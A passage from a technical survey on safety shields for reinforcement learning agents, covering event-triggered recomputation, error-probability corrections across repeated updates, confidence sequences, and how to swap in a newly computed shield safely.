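Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Event-triggered Learning*, study a sensor that reports to a distant receiver. Between messages, the receiver predicts the sensor's readings from a model. The sensor runs the same prediction and sends a message only when the error becomes too large. A poor model therefore changes the time between messages, and the program compares the average of the last n gaps with the average the model predicts. It learns a new model when the difference reaches

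τ_max · √( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

where τ_max is the longest gap allowed.

In one simulation, the model predicted an average gap of 28.6 steps. With n = 300, α = 0.05 and τ_max = 100, the threshold was about 7.8 steps. The first 300 gaps took 4,961 steps, an average of 16.5. This was about 12 steps below the prediction, so the trigger fired at the first test. Once the program had the correct model, the gaps grew longer.

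In a second simulation, the test on averages failed to detect that the model was wrong about both the system's stability and its noise, because the two errors cancelled out in the average gap. The sensor was sending about twice as many messages as it would have with a correct model. A test on the whole distribution of gaps detected the problem.

A program that monitors only a robot's overall accident rate could miss changes in the environment. If one crossing becomes more dangerous and another becomes safer, the overall rate may stay the same while the shield is wrong about both. Checking each action separately avoids this, but collecting enough data takes longer.

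*Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control* (Schlüter, Solowjow and Trimpe, 2019) applies the idea to a controller computed from a model, which is closer to a shield. The controller minimises a running cost based on deviations from the target and the effort needed to correct them. The program calculates the range this cost should fall in if the model is correct, and learns a new model when the cost leaves that range.

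In a simulation with a change every 10,000 steps, a trigger based on Hoeffding's inequality took 2,480 steps to detect the first change, missed the second, and took 435 and 1,838 steps to detect the other two. A trigger based on the full distribution of the cost detected all four within 50 to 280 steps. Much of the difference came from the window of data each needed, which was 2,400 steps for the Hoeffding trigger and 200 for the other. Shield designers face the same choice, since a test based on Hoeffding's inequality is simple and always valid but often slower to detect a change than an exact test.

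### Changes that could cross the risk limit

Many observations, such as slides in the top row of the tilted floor, can't affect the shield. A margin trigger uses the scores from the last resynthesis to avoid recomputing the shield after such observations. No source describes the tests below for shields, but they follow from the formula for P and the simulation lemma.

Let m be the smallest distance between any action's score and the threshold:

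m = min |P_h(s, a) − (1 − θ)|

If no transition distribution has moved by more than ε since the last resynthesis, no score has moved by more than hε. As long as

hε < m

a new shield would allow exactly the same actions. For a robust shield and a move with two outcomes, ε is the larger of the shifts in the two bounds. In states where the fallback rule applies, the shield compares two scores that can both move, so the distance between them and the margin κ has to exceed 2hε.

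This test never misses a necessary recomputation, but it triggers far too many. After 185 attempts with a risk of 10–30%, the crossing's worst-case score is 0.70, 0.10 below the threshold of 0.80. With h = 20, the test triggers a recomputation once either bound has moved by 0.005, which takes about 20 more attempts even if the estimate stays the same.

The problem is worse in large models because some action's score is almost always close to the threshold. If 1,000 actions have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the closest score is about 0.0005 from the threshold on average. With a horizon of 100, the test then tolerates changes of only 0.000005.

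A more precise test recalculates the scores of the action that has new data. The program needs to store V_k(s), the highest score in each state with k steps remaining, for every k below the horizon. It can then compute

P_k(s, a) = Σ T_now(s, a, s′) · V_{k−1}(s′)

for k from 1 to h. For a robust shield, T_now is the worst case within the current bounds. If the highest score in the state stays the same for every k, the new data can't affect any other action, because other scores depend on this state only through its highest score. The shield then changes only if this action's own score crosses the limit.

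In the cell above the pit, the highest score is always 1 because the robot can go up, so new data about the crossing affect only the crossing. If the estimate settles at 18%, the test fires once, after about 4,600 visits, whereas the doubling rule would wait until 8,192. When the test fires, the program can add the crossing to the allowed actions without a full resynthesis.

For a model with 2,000 states, four actions and a horizon of 100, the test takes 100 evaluations per step, compared with 800,000 for a full resynthesis. There are about 200,000 stored values.

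The test works less well for the safest action in a state. If that action carries some risk, every new observation changes the highest score slightly, and the effect can spread to many other states. In an environment where every action is risky, the test might trigger a recomputation at almost every step. The engineer could instead compute the shield with a stricter limit than required, as in the earlier drift example, and recompute it once hε reaches the difference between the two limits.

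*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a simple case. An agent, such as the snake in a computer game, chooses a route at certain points while its opponents move at random. When an opponent makes a decision, the software can compute a new shield if enough time remains before the agent's next choice. It does not need to update routes with no risk, because they are safe whatever the opponents do, and it can reuse earlier calculations for the other routes.

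*Magnifier* (2019), a paper on traffic control, describes ways to reduce repeated analysis in self-adaptive software, which checks a probabilistic model of itself or its surroundings while it runs. One technique repeats only part of the analysis of an MDP when its parameters change. Another, for models without choices, derives a formula before the program starts and inserts the current values later. For the crossing, the formula is 1 − p, where p is the probability of a slide, so the shield can allow the move whenever the upper bound on p is at most 20%. The formulas can become very long in larger models, and the agent's choices complicate them further.

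*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses a similar idea for shields that control physical systems such as trains. The shield contains bounds on unknown quantities, and the program tightens them as observations arrive. A proof made in advance covers all permitted values, so the program can tighten a bound without synthesizing a new shield. Brorholt and colleagues note that this method needs access to the equations that describe the environment, and that the same is true of the method in *Similarity-based Shield Adaptation under Dynamic Environment* (Senthilvelan, Li and Tei, 2023), which adapts a shield when the environment changes.

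### Events that the model rules out

Some observations need no statistics. If the model gives a transition a probability of zero and the agent observes it, the model is wrong. The program needs only to check whether

T_old(s, a, s′) = 0

for the transition it has just seen. Apart from sensor errors, this trigger gives no false alarms, but it may come late. A transition with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 attempts, and its first appearance may be the accident that the shield should have prevented.

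An accident alone is weaker evidence, because a probabilistic shield allows some risk. If each episode has a 5% chance of an accident, a trigger that reacts to every accident fires about once in 20 episodes even when the model is perfect. An accident should start a recomputation only if the model rules it out or accidents happen significantly more often than the model predicts.

The safety requirement may also change, for instance when a robot enters an area with stricter rules. The program then knows exactly what has changed, but the old shield may immediately become unsuitable. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, prepare for a range of requirements in advance, which took a few minutes in their experiments. Adapting the shield then took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds at each step, while computing a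 new one from scratch took up to five times as long.

### A shield that repairs its assumptions

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) report the most complete test of an event trigger on a shield in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield does not use probabilities. Engineers describe the task in GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1), a logical format in which the system must meet its guarantees as long as the environment meets the assumptions. Software can compute a shield from this description in polynomial time, which makes it practical to recompute the shield during operation.

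After every step, a checker compares the latest observation with the assumptions. If an assumption fails, the program pauses the agent and weakens that assumption until it permits the observation. It then checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees. If not, it looks for ways the environment could force a failure and weakens the guarantees as little as possible. Finally, it computes a new shield.

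One experiment simulates a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The engineers assume that high water and methane never occur together. This was true during training but not in the final evaluation, where the two rules sometimes conflicted. The repaired rules require pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. The program needs guidance to choose this repair, since allowing the pump to run in methane would also have resolved the conflict.

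Over ten training runs, the agent with the adaptive shield followed the repaired rules in every evaluation episode and earned an average reward of −765. An agent with a fixed shield earned −747 but broke the rules in every episode. That shield enforced both original rules where possible and let the agent decide when they conflicted. The shield still kept the agent within its safe region about 99% of the time, so the violations were brief. A controller that always followed one fixed strategy under the repaired rules also complied, but earned −1,018.

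The other experiment uses *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. The engineers assumed that the supply would fall by one unit per step, but during the evaluation it fell by two per step after reaching 48 of the maximum 64 units. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every evaluation episode with a fixed shield and in none with the adaptive shield. A shield designed for the faster rate from the start was equally safe and earned 75.6 points, compared with 58.8 for the adaptive one. This difference may be due to chance, since there were only five training runs and the standard errors were 13.9 and 20.4.

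Both experiments suit an event trigger because the agent can see that an assumption is broken before this causes an accident. The submarine still had plenty of oxygen when the rate changed. A single slide on the tilted floor provides no such warning, since the model already assigns each attempt an 18% chance of ending in a slide.

Some assumptions also can't be disproved by any finite set of observations. To guarantee that high water eventually recedes, Georgescu and colleagues assume that the methane will always clear again for at least two steps. However long the methane persists, it might still clear later, so they suggest warning an engineer after a long wait instead of starting a repair.

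### False alarms, slow drift and minimum gaps

A stricter trigger gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. *Event-triggered Pulse Control with Model Learning (if Necessary)* (2019) describes its confidence level as a tradeoff between the risk of keeping an inaccurate model and the risk of replacing a perfect one. The tradeoff becomes harder when a program runs many tests, because each test adds to the overall chance of a false alarm.

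Even a very low false-alarm rate can matter when real changes are rare. Schlüter and colleagues simulated nearly four billion steps and found false alarms on fewer than 0.01% of them, well below their target of 1%. But the system changed only once every 10,000 steps, so there could still have been almost one false alarm for every real change.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the program does next. If it recomputes the shield from the same data, it wastes some computing time and may disturb learning. If it discards the old data, a robust shield blocks the crossing again, and the robot has to repeat the long wait that lost it roughly 250,000 points. It would be wiser to set the old data aside and restore them if the results of the next few hundred attempts are consistent with them.

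Requiring the evidence to persist also reduces false alarms. Schlüter and colleagues tested their trigger on a real pendulum that a motor keeps upright. The cost had to stay outside the expected range for ten seconds, so that a brief knock would not start the learning. This rule delayed the trigger in the test. The initial model was wrong and the cost quickly left the range, but it returned briefly after 7.8 seconds. That restarted the ten-second count, so the trigger fired only after 17.8 seconds. The new model roughly halved the cost. About six minutes into the run, the researchers attached a weight to the pendulum, and the trigger detected that change too.

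A trigger can miss slow drift. Suppose the program compares each block of 1,000 attempts with the previous block and reacts to a difference of five percentage points. If the risk rises by one point per block, it can go from 18% to 28% without setting off the trigger. Comparing each block with the data used to compute the current shield avoids this problem.

Even then, detection may take too long. If the robot attempts the crossing once every 270 steps, a window of 100 attempts covers 27,000 steps. At a drift of 10⁻⁶ per step, it takes about 150,000 steps for the risk to rise from 18% to about 33%, the level needed for the window to contain 32 slides on average. The earlier example required a new shield every 1,000 steps at this rate of drift. Solowjow and Trimpe point out that a longer window detects smaller changes but takes longer to fill, so lengthening the window does not solve the problem.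 A trigger therefore can't replace a maximum age when the engineer expects drift and can estimate its speed.

A minimum gap between recomputations limits the harm from a trigger that fires too often. In *Event-triggered Learning for Resource-efficient Networked Control* (2018), the program waits for 2,000 messages before it runs the test, and restarts the count after learning a new model. In one simulation, the first test ran after about 90 seconds and led to a new model, and the trigger did not fire again.

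However, if the model changes just after a recomputation, the shield isn't updated until almost the whole gap between recomputations has passed. This delay is acceptable when the new data would only make the shield more permissive. If the data show that the shield may be unsafe, the program should ignore the gap and at least block the affected action while it computes a new shield.

### Triggers compared with fixed periods

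No published experiment appears to compare triggers with fixed periods for shields. Brorholt and colleagues tested only fixed periods, in environments that never changed. Georgescu and colleagues compared their adaptive shield with shields that never updated, so their results show that reacting to a change helps, but not whether a regular schedule would have worked as well. In *Seaquest*, for example, recomputing the shield from recent observations every few steps might also have saved the submarine.

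In a static environment, some triggers could do worse than a long fixed period. Width and shift triggers fire most often at the start, when each observation has the greatest effect. If the shield is recomputed each time the number of episodes doubles, ten of the 14 recomputations in a 10,000-episode run come before episode 1,000. Early first updates may have harmed Brorholt and colleagues' agents, so these triggers may need a minimum amount of data before the first recomputation.

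A fair comparison would give each schedule the same number of recomputations and test it in environments that change suddenly, drift slowly or stay the same. When the environment stays the same and its possible transitions are already known, contradiction and event triggers have little to detect, so the test would mostly measure their false alarms.

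## Keeping the error probability bounded over many recomputations

A 95% interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true value if the number of observations is fixed in advance. A program that keeps recomputing a robust shield also recomputes its intervals each time, and each new set may be wrong.

### How the misses add up

If ten successive shields each used fresh data to compute a 95% confidence interval for a single uncertain transition probability, the chance that at least one interval would miss the true value would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Programs usually add new data to the old, which lowers this chance because a shield that follows a correct one is likely to be correct too. Assuming exact 95% intervals, a normal approximation and the same amount of new data each time, the chance is about 19% over ten recomputations and 32% over fifty. It keeps rising with further recomputations.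 The law of the iterated logarithm, a classical result on random fluctuations, implies that an interval with a fixed confidence level will eventually miss if the program recomputes it forever.

Hoeffding intervals are wider than necessary, so the error that accumulates over repeated recomputations takes longer to become noticeable. At a true risk of 18%, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so a single interval excludes the true risk in roughly 1 of 2,500 cases. Clopper–Pearson intervals are much less conservative.

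Triggers make the problem worse because they start a recomputation at a moment that depends on the data. Suppose the crossing's true risk is 21%, the limit is 20%, and a margin trigger checks after every attempt whether the upper bound has dropped below the limit. If the trigger ever fires, the interval is wrong, because its upper bound is below the true risk. The program may recompute the shield only once, but it has checked the interval thousands of times, and any correction has to cover all of those checks.

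Even when the shield is recomputed on a fixed timetable, the sample size can vary. By episode 1,000 the robot may have tried the crossing 20 times or 200, depending partly on the outcomes, because a robot that slides into the pit early tends to avoid the crossing afterwards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keep the sample size fixed by drawing a set number of samples for each action from a simulator.

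### Dividing the error budget

An engineer can divide the total error probability among recomputations in the same way as among transitions. If there will be K recomputations, each can have an error probability of δ/K, which changes the Hoeffding half-width to

√( ln(2K/δ) / (2N) )

After 185 visits with δ = 0.05, ten planned recomputations widen the half-width from 0.100 to 0.127.

If the number of recomputations is unknown, the k-th can have an error probability of δ/(k(k+1)). The first uses half of δ, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. The total never exceeds δ, because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1) and the terms cancel when added up. Halving the share each time would also work, but the later shares would be needlessly small, making the confidence interval at the 20th recomputation 34% wider.

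To deal with the varying sample size, the program can compute each interval only when the visit count reaches a power of two, and keep it until the count doubles. There are 20 such counts below a million, so each interval is allowed an error probability of δ/20, however often the program checks or recomputes the shield. The drawback is that the latest data go unused. After 185 visits, the interval would still be based on the first 128, with a half-width of 0.16.

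*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* describes a shield with an error budget. The budget starts at the tolerated probability of failure, typically a value such as one in a million, and each statistical update uses some of it. The program skips any update that would use more than remains.

A separate policy, which may be learned, decides how much of the allowed error probability to use and how to weight the measurements. It may use information about which measurements are available but not their values, since it could otherwise select only the favourable ones. The program also never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle, because earlier measurements influence which states the system visits next.

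With Gaussian noise, dividing a total error probability of 10⁻⁶ equally among 1,000 updates increases the allowance for noise by only 26%. The ban on reusing data can increase it far more, because an update based on a hundredth of the data needs an allowance ten times as large.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the truth at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that this is equivalent to being valid at any randomly chosen time, so a trigger may inspect the interval after every attempt. For outcomes between 0 and 1, their simplest formula gives a half-width of

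0.85 · √( (ln ln(2N) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ)) / N )

The double logarithm comes from a technique called stitching. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) explains that the method divides the sample sizes into blocks, each longer than the last by a constant factor, and gives each block a share of the error budget. If the blocks double in length, N visits span about log₂ N blocks. If the shares also shrink slowly, the squared width grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks.

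Howard and colleagues recommend the simple formula only where a closed form is essential, because numerical methods give tighter bounds. They report that the more general intervals are less than twice as wide as the usual ones. The guarantee also holds for small samples, which matters because a shield may have to evaluate an action after 20 attempts. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) also discusses asymptotic confidence sequences, which extend the usual normal approximation but lack this small-sample guarantee.

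The observations don't need a constant mean, but if the floor's slide probability drifts, the confidence sequence covers only the average of the past probabilities. If the program discards its data after a sudden change, it starts a new sequence, which needs its own share of the error budget.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses bounds that hold for all states and all time steps at once. Where the program has no relevant data, the bound is infinite.

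UCRL2 achieves the same coverage with much wider bounds. At step t, its set of plausible models excludes the true one with probability at most δ/(15t⁶), and over all steps these probabilities add up to less than 7% of δ. In their regret proof, Jaksch and colleagues can ignore errors in the first T^(1/4) steps because these add at most √T to the regret. A guarantee that the agent will avoid accidents throughout training must also cover errors in those early steps.

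### What the corrections cost

The table compares half-widths after 185 visits. One column is for the crossing alone, with a total error probability of 5%, and the other is for a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions and a total error probability of 10%. The half-widths for divided error budgets assume sample sizes fixed in advance. For UCRL2, the table adapts the algorithm's formula for average rewards, evaluated at step 50,000, because its formula for transitions allows every slide probability from 0 to 1 at this point.

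| Method | Crossing alone | 1,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.100 | 0.164 |
| Equal shares, 10 recomputations | 0.127 | 0.182 |
| Decreasing shares, at the 10th recomputation | 0.151 | 0.199 |
| Confidence sequence | 0.148 | 0.199 |
| Equal shares, one million checks | 0.218 | 0.253 |
| UCRL2's formula | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Dividing the error budget widens the intervals least when there are few possible recomputation times. For the crossing alone, equal shares give narrower intervals than the confidence sequence up to about 84 recomputations, and decreasing shares do so up to the eighth. Over a million steps, running the trigger every 1,000 steps instead of every step reduces the number of checks to 1,000 and the half-width from 0.218 to 0.169.

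In the larger model, ten recomputations widen the interval by only 11%, compared with 27% for the crossing alone. The error budget is already split a thousand ways, so splitting it further widens the interval less.

The correction can still delay a useful action considerably. If the estimated risk stays at 18%, a robust shield allows the crossing after about 4,600 attempts without the correction, 7,500 with the error probability split equally over ten recomputations, and 11,100 with the confidence sequence. The reward lost while waiting is roughly 250,000, 400,000 and almost 600,000 points, respectively.

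### Testing a new shield on separate data

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses one data set to design a new shield and another to test it. The method also works for continuous states, such as a car's position and speed, if there are few enough variables to cover with a grid.

It assumes a linear MDP. The engineer supplies a fixed list of features for each state and action, and the probability of reaching any given set of next states must be a weighted sum of these features. The program estimates the unknown weights, so data from one state also help estimate the transition probabilities from others. The engineer must also provide an initial shield that is safe enough.

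The shield is built around a set of states. From each state in the set, some policy must be able to keep the agent inside the set for h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. An update has two phases:

1. In the growth phase, the agent trains under the current shield and adds its experience to the growth data. The program starts with all states that satisfy the safety requirement and removes those from which it can't show, using a lower confidence bound, that the agent can stay inside. Removing states may make others fail, so it repeats the test until the set stops changing. The result is a tentative shield.
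2. In the certification phase, the program collects a fresh batch of data and repeats the test once on the tentative set. If every state passes, the new set replaces the old one, with allowed actions computed from the certification data. Otherwise, the old shield stays in force.

Growth and certification need separate data because the growth phase selects states that look safe in its own data. A state that looks safe by luck would probably pass a second test on the same data. The growth phase does not use the certification batch, so the tentative set counts as fixed in the certification test. The program can therefore reuse all its growth data at every update.

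The certification data must come from independent runs under a fixed policy, and the agent may not learn from them. This policy must not depend on the current shield, so the latest shield can't protect the runs. A fixed policy that stays within the initial shield could protect them, but it might collect little data near the new states. For a horizon longer than one step, the proof also requires a separate data set for each step of the backward calculation.

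The theorem covers a single certification: with probability at least 1 − δ, the tentative set either fails the test or is safe enough. With δ = 0.05, the share of accepted shields that are sound can still be below 95%. For example, if the growth phase produced 100 sets, all unsound, up to five could pass on average, and every accepted shield would be unsound.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the whole sequence of updates without a further correction. With δ = 0.05 at each of 20 certifications, the theorem guarantees only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of making no false acceptance, even with fresh data each time. Hashimoto and colleagues leave sharper error accounting for repeated updates to future work. With fresh batches, allowing the k-th certification an error probability of δ/(k(k+1)) would keep the total error probability within δ. Tests that reject a set must be counted too, because each could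 have produced a false acceptance.

Their algorithm has an optional rule that accepts a new set only if it contains all of the current one, so that noise in the data can't shrink the shield. But if a false acceptance lets in an unsafe state, the rule also prevents later updates from removing it.

The shield was tested on a modified version of *MountainCar*, a standard task in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to get out. DQN and SARSA agents were trained with 30 random seeds each. A run counted as fully safe if the car stayed within the permitted range of positions and speeds throughout 4,000 training steps.

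| Agent | Fully safe runs | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN, shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA, shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The difference in safety is large, but 30 safe runs out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% per run. The results also don't test the theorem's error probability. Hashimoto and colleagues set the width of the confidence bounds with a tuning parameter instead of the theoretical level, and the car's movements contain no randomness. They do not report how many tentative shields failed certification.

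### Shields without a correction

Galesloot et al. and Hamel-De le Court et al. each compute one shield from one batch of data, so an engineer would need to correct for repeated updates only if they later recomputed either shield from more data.

Brorholt and colleagues recompute their shields repeatedly, but in the version with Hoeffding intervals they divide a total error probability of 10% only among the transitions, not among the updates. A run of 10,000 episodes with the default period has ten shields, nine of them based on data. The error probabilities of these nine add up to 90%, so the theory guarantees only a 10% chance that all nine models are correct.

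If we ignore the randomness of the sample sizes, the expected number of wrong models among the nine is still at most 0.9 with the uncorrected intervals. Even this bound would no longer hold if a trigger determined the update times. With 1,000 uncertain transitions, dividing the error probability among the nine updates as well as the transitions would widen the intervals by about a tenth.

The default intervals, which update linearly, have no error probability to divide among recomputations. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that they have held up in experiments, but in the running example the interval of about 19% to 24% excludes the true risk of 18%.

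Such misses become more common with more data, because these intervals narrow in proportion to 1/N while the typical error of the estimate shrinks only as 1/√N. With the default settings and a wide prior, the interval for the crossing misses the true risk about 40% of the time after 185 attempts and 85% of the time after 4,600.

Only misses where the upper bound is too low matter for safety, and their frequency rises from about 7% to 37%. But the errors become smaller, and after 4,600 attempts the estimate is typically off by about half a percentage point. After that many attempts, a shield with these intervals is therefore unlikely to allow a move whose risk is far above the limit, but it may often allow one whose risk is slightly above it.

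## Computing the new shield in the background and putting it in force

A simulator can pause while the software computes a new shield, as Pranger and colleagues' traffic simulation did, but a physical robot often has to keep moving. An earlier method by Zhu and colleagues computes a new shield after a change, but Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues criticise it for not addressing what happens to the agent before the new shield is ready.

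The old shield should stay in force until the new one can replace it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* found that, in most experiments on a two-player version of the game Snake, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents that had never had one.

### From frozen counts to a new shield

The software can replace a shield without pausing the agent in five steps:

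1. Copy the transition counts and note the current step. New observations go into the live counts and leave the copy unchanged.
2. Start a separate process that turns the copy into a model and computes a shield from it.
3. Let the agent go on acting under the old shield while the program counts transitions and runs its triggers.
4. Check the new shield against the observations that arrived during the computation.
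5. Replace the whole shield at once, at a permitted moment.

The copy takes little memory. With 2,000 states, four actions per state and three possible outcomes per action, it contains 24,000 counts. Without the copy, the process would read some counts early and others late, so the shield would not match the data from any single moment.

The check in step 4 can reuse the contradiction trigger. If recent outcomes already contradict the new model, the program should discard the new shield and start again from newer data. It should also confirm that every state has an allowed action and list the actions on which the old and new shields differ.

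*A Real-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Robot Control* (Hester, Quinlan and Stone, 2011) describes a similar system for reinforcement learning without a shield. One thread acts, another updates the model and a third plans. The model thread adds new observations to a copy of the model and then swaps the copy for the original, so the planning thread has to wait only during the swap.

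Parallel agents were tested on *MountainCar* against sequential agents, which finished all their computation before each action. In the first five episodes, the parallel agents earned significantly less reward when they acted 25 or 100 times a second, but at ten times a second they did not differ significantly from a sequential agent with the same planner. The parallel agents needed at most five extra episodes to learn the task, but they completed the first episode within 20 seconds, while the sequential agents took 142 or 1,541 seconds depending on the planner. When each thread had its own processor core, the parallel agent outperformed the sequential one in episodes 3 to 14.

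The planner in this design updates the policy state by state, which does not suit shields because the agent may act on a mixture of old and new values. Suppose a new shield allows a robot to step onto a bridge because recent data show that the far exit is safe. If the program has updated the entry for the near bank but not the one for the bridge, the robot can step onto the bridge, where the old entry still blocks the exit. To avoid this, the program can store the new shield separately and then switch the agent to it in a single operation.

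### How old the data can get

Suppose the program freezes the data every u steps, the computation takes c steps, and the finished shield waits w steps for a permitted moment. A shield based on data from step t comes into force at step t + c + w. Its successor uses data from step t + u and replaces it at step t + u + c + w. Just before the replacement, the old shield reaches its

greatest age = u + c + w

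For a guarantee, c and w must be the longest times that can occur, not the averages.

If the robot takes ten steps a second, a one-minute synthesis lasts 600 steps. In the earlier drift example, the maximum allowed age was 1,000 steps. With a wait of up to five steps, the program would have to start a new synthesis at least every 395 steps, which a single process can't do because it is still running the previous one. If it starts each synthesis as soon as the last one ends, u equals c and the greatest age is 1,205 steps. Two processes that take turns, with a start every 300 steps, reduce this to 905 steps.

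Alternatively, the software can widen the model's intervals in advance to allow for the delay. At a drift of 10⁻⁶ per step, an age of 1,205 steps requires widening them by only about 0.0012 on each side.

Computing time doesn't change the best fixed period, as long as that period is longer than the computation. If losses grow steadily with age, a delay of c + w adds the same loss per episode whatever the period. Using the earlier figure of 0.0001 points lost per episode for each episode of age, and five steps per episode, a delay of 605 steps adds about 0.012 points of loss per episode.

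Triggers can also request new shields faster than the software can compute them. Suppose a request arrives every 300 steps, each synthesis takes 600 steps, and the program saves a copy of the data at each request and handles the requests in order. After 30,000 steps, it has finished only half of the requests, the latest shield uses data from around step 15,000, and the backlog is still growing.

The program should merge waiting requests instead. It only needs to record that at least one is outstanding. When the process becomes free, the program freezes the newest counts and serves all the waiting requests with one synthesis. A request that arrives just after a freeze waits for two computations and one swap, at most 2c + w steps. Hester and colleagues merge model updates in the same way, sometimes adding hundreds of observations at once.

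Restarting the synthesis at every new request would be worse, because no synthesis would finish if requests came every 300 steps. The program should abandon a running synthesis only if new data contradict the frozen data.

### What the delay costs in reward

*Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents that receive an episode's observations some time after it ends. A fixed computing delay has much the same effect, since the policy in force reflects only older data. Of the paper's two methods, active updating computes a new policy as soon as feedback arrives, while lazy updating keeps the same policy throughout an epoch.

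Under lazy updating, the part of the regret bound that comes from uncertain estimates does not depend on the delays. They enter through a separate term of at most

H · J · ψ

for episodes of H steps and J epochs, where ψ depends on the length of the delays. With H = 20, J = 100 and ψ = 30, this is 60,000 points if the agent can lose at most one point per step. Under the doubling rule, J grows only logarithmically, so over a long run this term becomes small compared with the rest of the bound.

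A fixed delay adds to the total loss instead of multiplying it. Suppose the n-th use of an action loses f(n) points, and this loss falls as data accumulate. If the policy always lags d uses behind, the n-th use loses f(n − d) points. The losses form the same series as before, only d uses later, so the total rises by at most d times the initial loss.

On the tilted floor, a delay of 605 steps postpones when a robust shield first allows the crossing. During the delay, the robot makes about 88 extra detours, averaging 6.9 moves each, and loses about 72 points. It has already lost roughly 250,000 points while collecting the data.

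### Why the moment of the swap matters

Heck and colleagues construct shields that bound the risk of a whole run in a known MDP. Their program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, and records the choices the agent proposes. It adds a recorded choice to the shield if even the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield permits would stay within the risk limit.

Updating such a shield between episodes is safe, but updating it at every step may not be. Heck and colleagues prove this with an example in which chance sends the agent to one of two states. The agent could be a robot that enters a building and ends up in the left or right room with equal probability. In each room, it can take a safe action or one that certainly leads to disaster. The risk limit is 50%, and the robot always tries to take the disastrous action.

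If the program updates the shield between episodes, it blocks the fatal action the first time the robot proposes it. Suppose this happens in the left room. Allowing the action there gives a total risk of 50%, so the program adds it to the allowed actions for the next episode. When the robot later proposes the fatal action in the right room, the program blocks it, because allowing it in both rooms would raise the total risk to 100%.

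Now suppose the program updates the shield at every step. The robot enters the left room and proposes the fatal action. The program calculates a total risk of 50% and allows the action immediately. If the robot had entered the right room, the program would have started from the same initial shield, made the same calculation and allowed the fatal action there. Disaster is therefore certain, even though every shield the program can produce is safe.

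| Fatal action allowed | Left room | Right room | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the left only | disaster | safe | 50% |
| On the right only | safe | disaster | 50% |
| In whichever room the robot enters | disaster | disaster | 100% |

The guarantee offsets the danger in one room against the safety of the other. It holds only if the same shield would be in force whichever room the robot enters. Updating the shield between episodes ensures this, because the program fixes the shield before chance determines which room the robot enters.

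Background synthesis can cause the same problem even with two shields fixed in advance. Suppose the old shield allows the fatal action only on the left and the new one only on the right. If the program swaps them only when the robot stands still, and the robot stands still only in the right room, the old shield applies on the left and the new one on the right, so the risk is again 100%. The best time to swap is therefore at the end of an episode. In a task without episodes, the engineer could treat each return to a safe base as the end of one and apply the risk limit to each trip.

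Waiting until the end of each episode to update the shield had little downside in Heck and colleagues' experiments. They tested an agent that pursued reward without regard to safety in a slippery corridor with a risk limit of 20%. The classical shield allowed 2% of the agent's choices, a shield updated after each episode allowed 94%, and a shield built in advance from a million recorded steps allowed 97%.

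The problem remains when the model is learned, because a known MDP is a special case of a learned one, with intervals of zero width. The positive result can also carry over, with an allowance for error. If a robust shield uses only data from earlier episodes and its model is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the next episode is at most the limit plus δ. Heck and colleagues likewise require formal guarantees on the model's accuracy before combining their shields with adaptive models.

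Not every shield depends on such offsets:

- The shields of Brorholt and colleagues don't bound the risk of a whole run, so a swap during an episode has no such bound to break.
- A classical shield tolerates no risk in either room. The program can replace it at any step if both models include every transition that can really happen and the robot's current state lies in the new winning region.
- With the violation budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent divides its budget between the rooms before chance decides. A swap is safe if both models are correct, the program carries the remaining budget over, and the new shield can still meet it. If the program resets the budget instead, an agent that has already taken a 20% risk can take another, for a total of 36%.

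### Loosening can wait, tightening can't

A new shield may allow some actions that the old one blocked and block others that it allowed. The program can wait until the episode ends to allow the first group, but it should block the second immediately. For the rest of the episode, the agent may take only the actions that both shields allow.

If the old shield was safe, this temporary shield is safe too, no matter when it takes effect, because it blocks everything the old one would have blocked. In the two-room example, the old and new shields never both permit the same fatal action. Switching shields while the robot is in the right room therefore leaves it only the safe action there, and the total risk stays at 50%.

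With learned models, the two shields may have no action in common. In the earlier example with two routes, a shield based on little data allowed only route A, and a later one allowed only route B. In that case, the program should follow the new shield because it is based on more data.

If there is evidence that the old shield is unsafe, it is too risky to leave it unchanged even while the new one is being computed. On the tilted floor, the contradiction trigger fires about 34 attempts after the oil spill. If the program then starts a one-minute synthesis and leaves the old shield unchanged, a robot that keeps trying to cross makes about 155 more attempts, since an episode on the oily route lasts about 3.8 steps on average, and it falls more than 90 times. Blocking the crossing as soon as the trigger fires prevents nearly all of these falls. If the trigger fired by mistake, the robot would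 lose only about 70 points by taking the detour for a minute.

### What the agent can do in the meantime

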